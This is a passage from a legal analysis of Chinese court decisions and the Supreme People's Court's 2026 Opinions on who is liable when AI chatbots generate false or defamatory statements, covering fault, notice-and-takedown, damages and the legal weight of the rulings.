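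Complying with an injunction may be difficult, because a company can't simply delete one sentence from a model the way it can delete a post. It can filter the answers or block the name, with the side effects that Li experienced. German courts can fine a company up to €250,000 for each breach, but only if the company is to blame, so its precautions matter again at that stage.

German law also offers a more careful approach to the search suggestions that Li complained about. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice decided that Google could be responsible for unlawful autocomplete suggestions, but Cheng explains that this is usually so only if it failed to review them after a complaint. A court using that test would have examined what Baidu did after Li's letter of 27 September. This seems better than rejecting his complaint outright, especially if one of the suggestions led him to the false answer.

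### When the user is liable

People who publish a chatbot's falsehoods can be liable themselves. *Workers' Daily* describes a case from the Binjiang District People's Court in Hangzhou. A blogger had published an AI-generated article that presented an unrelated business as an important subsidiary of a well-known company, and the company sued over harm to its commercial reputation and competitive interests. The court found that the blogger had published the article for profit, knew that AI had written it and that it might be false, and had neither checked it properly nor labelled it prominently. It ordered the blogger to publish a correction and pay ¥30,000.

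The blogger's knowledge matters here. A notice that answers may be wrong gives a provider some protection against claims by a user who reads it, but it also makes that user more blameworthy for publishing an answer without checking it.

A Beijing Internet Court case shows that it is not enough for an AI system to search the web. After a livestreaming host died, a man asked a chatbot for a video script about the death that would encourage people to look after their health. He then told it to add material from online reports, and it consulted several articles. His video claimed that the host worked 15 hours a day and that the host's team had pressed for more broadcasts despite a doctor's advice to rest. The host's agency sued for ¥30,000 and an apology.

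The defendant submitted a screen recording to prove that AI had written the script from public reports. The court said he still had to check the sources, and he could not show that the claims about the agency were true. Viewers had criticised the agency in the comments, which was evidence of harm to its reputation. He had to apologise through his account and pay compensation. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) dates the decision to March and reports that he did not label the video as AI-generated.

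Liability is easier to decide when a user sets out to humiliate somebody. Cheng describes another Beijing case, in which a man used AI to turn an acquaintance's profile picture into a partly nude cartoon and posted it in a group chat. The court treated the software as his tool and found that he acted intentionally.

A user's liability does not automatically clear the provider. If Riehl had published ChatGPT's accusation without checking it, he would have made a new publication, but OpenAI would still have been the source of the text. Xu Wei would hold the user alone responsible for the additional harm, citing Article 1175 of the Code, which makes a third party liable for damage it causes. That is reasonable when a user spreads something they know to be false, but less so when a provider advertises its chatbot as a tool for writing news, because the provider should then expect users to publish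 what it writes.

### How much a provider should pay

Xu Wei wrote in his 2025 article on damages that no Chinese court had yet ruled on a generative AI provider's infringement of personality rights. One has since ruled in the Nanjing case, so his proposals can now be compared with a real decision.

Xu argues for modest damages because a provider whose model generates a falsehood has usually been careless rather than malicious, and a private chat normally reaches few people. The victim's loss and the provider's gain are hard to calculate, so judges will mostly have to estimate a sum or use amounts set by statute. Xu also thinks that providers should not usually pay for emotional distress.

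These reasons work best for harm that is hard to value in money. They are weaker when the victim can prove a financial loss, because Chinese tort law generally aims to compensate for the loss, however slight the fault. If Li had shown that the false statement about a conviction cost him a client worth ¥100,000, the court would not have had a good reason to award him less because Baidu was only careless. The argument about reach is also weaker for a search page that many people can see than for a private chat.

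Xu would let victims recover some costs that they often overlook. The cost of the first complaint to a provider would not normally qualify, because he thinks the provider is usually not yet at fault. But if that complaint is adequate and the provider fails to act in time, the victim could recover the cost of further complaints. Li complained repeatedly, so he might have received a small award under this approach if he had kept proof of his expenses.

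A model may also repeat the falsehood after the trial. Xu suggests compensating victims in advance if repetition is likely and the provider cannot readily prevent it. Judges could take technical advice and consider how often the model had already made the same statement. This would be hard to apply because one update to the model could completely change the likelihood of repetition. Xu answers that courts assess damage as it stands at the trial. It seems simpler to order the provider to stop the false answers and let the victim bring a new claim if the model repeats them.

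The Nanjing court chose an apology, a remedy Xu considers unsuitable. He would replace apologies with a correction, which the provider could send to users who had seen the false answer or publish on a special page. This makes sense because a letter to Li does not correct the belief of readers who still think he went to prison. The court worried, however, that publicity would spread the harm, and a public page stating that a lawyer is not a convicted bomber could well do that. Sending the correction only to users who saw the false answer avoids this problem, if the provider still has the records to find them.

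## Legal weight: what the judgment and the Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions settle

The Hangzhou and Nanjing courts disagreed about how far a provider can control what its model generates, and neither ruling is a binding precedent for other courts. A Chinese judgment binds the parties to the case. Judges in later cases apply legislation, and they can find an earlier judgment persuasive or disregard it.

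### The status of a "first case"

An earlier decision carries more weight if the Supreme People's Court has singled it out. The most formal way to do this is to issue a guiding case (指导性案例), which the court's judicial committee must approve. Judges should refer to guiding cases in similar disputes, and if a party relies on one, the judge must explain whether it applies. Even a guiding case can only support a judge's reasoning, because the judgment must rest on legislation. In February 2026 the court issued a guiding case about a driver surnamed Wang. According to National Business Daily's summary, a person who switches on driver assistance is still the driver and remains responsible for safety.

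The People's Court Case Database, which the Supreme People's Court opened in February 2024, contains the guiding cases and many more reference cases. Judges should search it before they decide and take similar cases into account. Courts also publish "typical cases" to show how they apply the law. These are not binding, and the National Law Review notes that a case selected by a local court may have limited authority unless the Supreme People's Court has also selected it. The Supreme People's Court's president, Zhang Jun, likes typical cases because they are quick to produce. According to Susan Finder's blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, the court issued or helped to issue nearly two dozen groups of them in the last two months of 2025.

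The published accounts do not describe the Hangzhou judgment as a guiding case or a database entry. They call it the country's first case of its kind, but being first gives it no legal rank. Neither side appealed, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning, although the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court publicised the case in June 2026.

The judgment can still have some influence. Under 2020 guidance, judges looking for similar cases should search the decisions of the Supreme People's Court, their province's high court, the court directly above theirs, and their own court. A judge at the Hangzhou Internet Court would therefore have good reason to read Liang's case. A judge in another province would probably see it only if a lawyer brought it up, and a lawyer without the full judgment could offer little more than a press summary.

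The type of court may also give the ruling more influence. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction* (2025) reports that the Supreme People's Court wants internet courts to hear new and complex online cases and leave routine ones to other courts. Judges elsewhere may well look to internet courts for ideas on chatbots.

### A normative document

The Supreme People's Court issued the Opinions on 7 September 2026, and they took effect the same day. Their 24 articles are in five parts, which the court's announcement describes as general principles (Articles 1 and 2), torts (3 to 11), intellectual property (12 to 16), procedure and crime (17 to 20), and the courts' working arrangements (21 to 24).

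The Opinions are a normative document, not a judicial interpretation (司法解释). The Supreme People's Court issues judicial interpretations under powers granted by national legislation, and judges can cite them as the basis of a judgment. Judges can use a normative document to explain how they read the Civil Code, but they must cite the Code itself as the basis of the judgment. Sarah Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinions create no new law but have significant practical authority. That seems right, because a trial judge who departs from the highest court's published guidance is more likely to be reversed on appeal.

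Finder explains in Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026) why the court issued opinions rather than a judicial interpretation. Judicial interpretations are meant to last, so drafting them is often slow. AI disputes were multiplying and China had no general AI legislation, so the court needed something faster. The drafters consulted local courts, government bodies, industry and selected scholars, but not the general public.

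The Opinions guide how judges apply existing law, so judges can presumably use them in disputes over earlier events. They do not reopen Liang's case, which ended with a final judgment nine months earlier.

### Fault under Article 3

Article 3 makes fault liability under Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code the default for harm involving AI. Courts apply another rule only where legislation clearly provides for presumed fault or liability without fault. According to *People's Daily*, the reason is to avoid excessive liability while the technology and industry are at an early stage. The Hangzhou court gave the same reason, among others.

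To decide whether somebody was at fault, and how seriously, judges should consider:

- the setting in which people use the system, and how autonomous it is;
- the transparency of the technology and of the information about it;
- its potential risks and how widely they could spread;
- the measures that developers and providers took to prevent or reduce harm, and what was technically possible;
- how well the user of the AI system could foresee and control the harm.

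The last factor concerns people who use AI in a way that injures someone else, such as a blogger who publishes a generated article. Zhao applies it to "the parties" in general, but Article 3 mentions only users. The nearest equivalent for providers is in Article 2, under which courts should distinguish general-purpose from specialised models, and open from closed ones, partly by how much control is possible.

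The words "technically possible" could matter a great deal. The Hangzhou court accepted measures that were standard in the industry, but Article 3 does not mention industry practice. A claimant could rely on the models that already declined to answer far more often in 2025, even if few companies used the technique. The provider would reply that judges have to weigh this factor against others, and that under Article 2 they must also tolerate failure in innovation. Neither argument is conclusive, but the claimant's is easier to make under Article 3 than under the Hangzhou court's test.

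Transparency could also help a claimant. If a company will not explain whether its chatbot searched for anything before answering, a judge could count that against the company.

Sun Haoliang, the law professor who wrote about the Opinions in *Legal Daily*, thinks high-risk uses such as medicine and finance call for more care but do not change the liability rule. The Hangzhou court similarly expected more from services in health care, counselling and companionship. Bad financial advice, however, usually causes only financial loss, and the court was reluctant to award compensation for that kind of loss.

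### The notice rule

Article 7 applies when generated content harms someone's reputation, privacy or another personality right. If that person notifies the provider and the provider does not promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the content from being generated again, the provider is liable for the harm. The notice must include preliminary evidence of the infringement and the person's real identity.

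The court modelled this on the complaint rule for online platforms in Article 1195 of the Civil Code. Unlike a forum post, a chatbot's next false answer cannot be deleted in advance, because it is generated only when someone asks for it. Sun explains that a valid notice therefore does not need to include a web address, and that the provider's measures can include blocking the prompts that produce the content.

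Zhou Jiahai, the head of the Supreme People's Court's research office, explained the reasoning in a CCTV report. A model's output depends on its training data, its parameters and the user's prompt. Providers cannot know every prompt in advance, and the volume of output is enormous, so the law can't require them to predict, review and block each infringing answer. But they can act once someone tells them about a particular falsehood. The Hangzhou court similarly found no general duty to review generated content.

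The two articles differ on how much the provider owes. Suppose a chatbot tells people that a dentist has lost her licence, and she loses ¥20,000 in cancelled appointments. She then sends the provider a copy of the licence and proof of her identity, but the provider does nothing for two months, and she loses another ¥30,000. If the claim had been made in a forum post, Article 1195 would have made the platform liable, together with the person who wrote it, for the increase in harm after the notice, which is ¥30,000.

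Article 7 refers to "the harm caused" without that limit, so the dentist could ask for the whole ¥50,000. The provider's best answer is that ignoring a complaint cannot cause earlier losses. A court would probably accept that and award ¥30,000, unless she could show that the provider was already at fault.

She might be able to. A *People's Court Daily* article on the drafting reports that the judicial committee did not rule out using Article 1197 of the Code, which covers platforms that knew or should have known of an infringement. Lawyers call this the red flag rule. The Opinions contain no separate article on it, but members of the drafting group discussed it in a published commentary. If the provider's own tests had shown that its chatbot regularly invented disciplinary records for dentists, the provider would have trouble claiming that it had to wait for a letter.

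This approach is hard to reconcile with the Nanjing ruling, which treated Baidu as the publisher of its own answer. The drafters thought generative AI was similar enough to ordinary online services to borrow the platform rule, even though no user writes the text. Baidu's application for a retrial could let a court choose between the two approaches.

Article 7 also covers users who maliciously induce a model to generate infringing content, such as by entering prompts designed to produce a libel. The user is liable for the harm. If the injured person notifies the provider and it doesn't act in time, that person can claim against both the user and the provider. Asking an ordinary question and receiving a false accusation does not count as malicious inducement.

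Article 8 explains how courts should apply the Civil Code's personality rights injunctions in urgent cases. Si Yanli, a deputy head of the research office, gave *China Youth Daily* the example of a person whose face appears in fabricated sexual content. If delay would cause damage that is hard to repair, a court can, without waiting for a full trial, order both the user and the AI provider to act.

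### Did Liang give notice?

Liang told the chatbot that it was wrong and, according to Song and Wang, made these corrections within the conversation. None of the accounts mentions a complaint to the company before he sued.

The notice rule would not have applied to Liang in any case, because no personality right was at stake. A false statement about a campus does not injure the reputation or privacy of the person who asked. The college has its own reputation, but it would have little ground to complain that a chatbot had credited it with an extra campus, and Liang had no authority to complain on its behalf.

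When a chatbot libels the user it is talking to, it still matters whether telling the chatbot counts as notifying the provider, as Article 7 requires. The Hangzhou court held that an AI system cannot be anyone's agent or messenger. By that reasoning, a message to a chatbot does not reach the company merely because the company's software received it. The identity requirement also suggests that a chat message is not enough, since people seldom prove who they are in a chat, though the company may already have their details from registration.

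There should be an exception when the company tells users to report errors in the chat. It has then chosen the chat as its channel for reports and should not be able to deny receiving them. Article 15 of the Interim Measures requires providers to offer a convenient way to complain, so a company with no working complaints channel would also have a weak argument that users had chosen the wrong one.

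Even if a chat message counted as notice, Liang's first objection would have been a poor one, because he called the chatbot a liar without supplying evidence. His second message contained the college's official admissions information, and the chatbot then admitted the mistake. The company could call that a prompt correction, but it would be a correction for Liang alone, since the model could have given the next user the same false answer. Article 7 is about stopping the content, so an apology in one conversation should not be enough.

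### Defective AI products

The Opinions treat AI products separately from generative AI services. Sun writes that judges should decide whether an AI product is defective based on factors including its nature and purpose, its capacity to learn by itself, and how much control the user has over it. On his reading, product liability covers physical products that contain AI, such as self-driving cars. Generative AI mainly produces digital information and does not directly cause physical injury, so the fault rule normally applies to it.

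That supports the Hangzhou court's decision to class the chatbot as a service, although wrong medical answers can injure people too.

The rules for cars are the most detailed. National Business Daily reports that when a defect in a car causes an accident, the injured person can claim from the producer or the seller. If a defect combines with a driver's mistake while driver assistance is available, the injured person can also claim from the driver. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University adds, in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), that each liable party pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if the shares are too difficult to determine.

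Courts can also require carmakers to hand over the event records needed to find the cause of an accident. Someone in Liang's position would find a chatbot's logs just as useful, but would have to rely on the general rules about evidence to get them.

### The Opinions and the judgment compared

| Question | Hangzhou judgment | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule governs harm from a chatbot's answer? | Fault | Fault, unless legislation provides otherwise |
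| Must the provider check every answer beforehand? | No, but it must review strictly for prohibited content | No, according to Zhou Jiahai, but it must act after notice in personality-rights cases |
| How much care is enough? | Clear warnings and industry-standard accuracy measures | A list of factors, including what was technically possible |
| Do specialised services owe more care? | Yes | Courts should distinguish general from specialised models |
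| Does a promise that a model makes up bind the company? | Not on these facts | No rule among the subjects the court lists |
| Can a user recover money lost through a wrong answer? | Only by proving fault, loss and causation | No special rule, so Article 3 applies |

Providers anywhere in China can now cite Article 3 of the Opinions for the fault rule, which previously rested on the authority of one court in Hangzhou. The finding on the promise lacks this support, because the Opinions' tort rules do not cover how companies make binding declarations. A court in another city could decide that a similar offer was binding without contradicting Article 3 or Article 7.

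Officials have said that the Opinions leave out two copyright questions for lack of agreement: whether copyright protects AI-generated content, and whether developers may train models on works without permission. They have not mentioned promises by chatbots, so it is unclear whether the drafters disagreed about such promises or did not consider them.

Article 3 also leaves a less obvious gap for purely financial loss. It applies to "civil rights and interests", the same broad phrase as in the Civil Code, and does not specify when an incorrect answer that causes only such loss is wrongful. The student who missed an application deadline in the earlier example would therefore face the same difficulty as before, but with a somewhat better argument on fault.

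Copyright owners have received more help than users in proving their claims. According to *China Youth Daily*, once copyright owners produce initial evidence of copying, a developer that denies infringement has to provide evidence about its training data, training process and how the model works. A similar duty would help users who claim that a company did too little to prevent a false answer, because they have just as little access to the evidence.

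The Opinions also require people who use AI in court filings to disclose that use and to check any legislation and cases the AI cites. Users remain responsible for what they submit, so someone who sued on a chatbot's advice could not excuse citing a fictitious case by blaming the chatbot.

### What the drafters thought of the Hangzhou case

The court set up the drafting group in 2025. The group studied foreign law, cases in the database, and frequent questions on the Court Answers Platform, where judges seek legal guidance. The judicial committee then examined the group's draft line by line.

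*People's Court Daily* mentions the country's first hallucination case, in which the provider was not liable, and another about an invented criminal charge, in which the provider was liable. The article does not name the courts, but the descriptions match the Hangzhou and Nanjing cases. It says both disputes attracted wide attention but does not endorse the reasoning in either. The mention shows that the Supreme People's Court's newspaper considered the Hangzhou case significant, but it does not raise the judgment's legal status.

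The committee's comments in the article are much harder on companies than the fault rule might suggest. It wanted judges to restrain the profit motive of AI developers and providers and make them take more responsibility for safety, and it said companies cannot take the profits without also accepting the liability.

Other statements put more emphasis on protecting the industry. The court's work report that March mentioned a "margin for error" in technological innovation (Dang, 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*). Shen told 央视新闻 that the most disputed issue in the drafting was the fear that new rules would obstruct the technology. That fear is fairly clear in Article 7, which begins with an instruction to courts to be cautious about holding generative AI providers liable. The committee's sterner remarks appear only in the newspaper. A claimant's lawyer can quote them,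 but Article 3's factors will be more useful.

### Legislation and later cases

China still has no general AI law. A Merits & Tree newsletter for July 2026 reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, wanted to speed one up. That month Hangzhou also released for comment draft regulations to promote its AI industry. The regulations could encourage companies to adopt better safeguards, but only national legislation can change the basic rules of civil liability.

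On 25 August 2026, the national legislature's standing committee received a more specific bill, a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on self-driving cars. Under the draft, if a car breaks traffic rules while driving itself, the authorities would deal with the manufacturer or importer. The bill would not affect chatbots, but it shows that legislators are willing to hold a company responsible for what its system does when the company, rather than the user, is in control.

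No reported judgment since September appears to apply the Opinions to a user misled by a wrong answer. The Supreme People's Court plans to address unsettled questions through reference cases and answers to judges before it writes firmer rules. Higher courts can also take over cases that would establish a rule or resolve inconsistent decisions, according to *People's Court Daily*. A claim over ¥10,000 would normally start in a court like the one that heard Liang's, but an intermediate court could try it instead, and any appeal would then go to the province's high court.

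A better test case on promises than Liang's would be one like that of Gong, the used-car buyer who says the seller's own bot told him the price included the transfer fee. A court would have to decide whether a company is bound by the kind of statement it installed the bot to make, when the customer had good reason to believe it.
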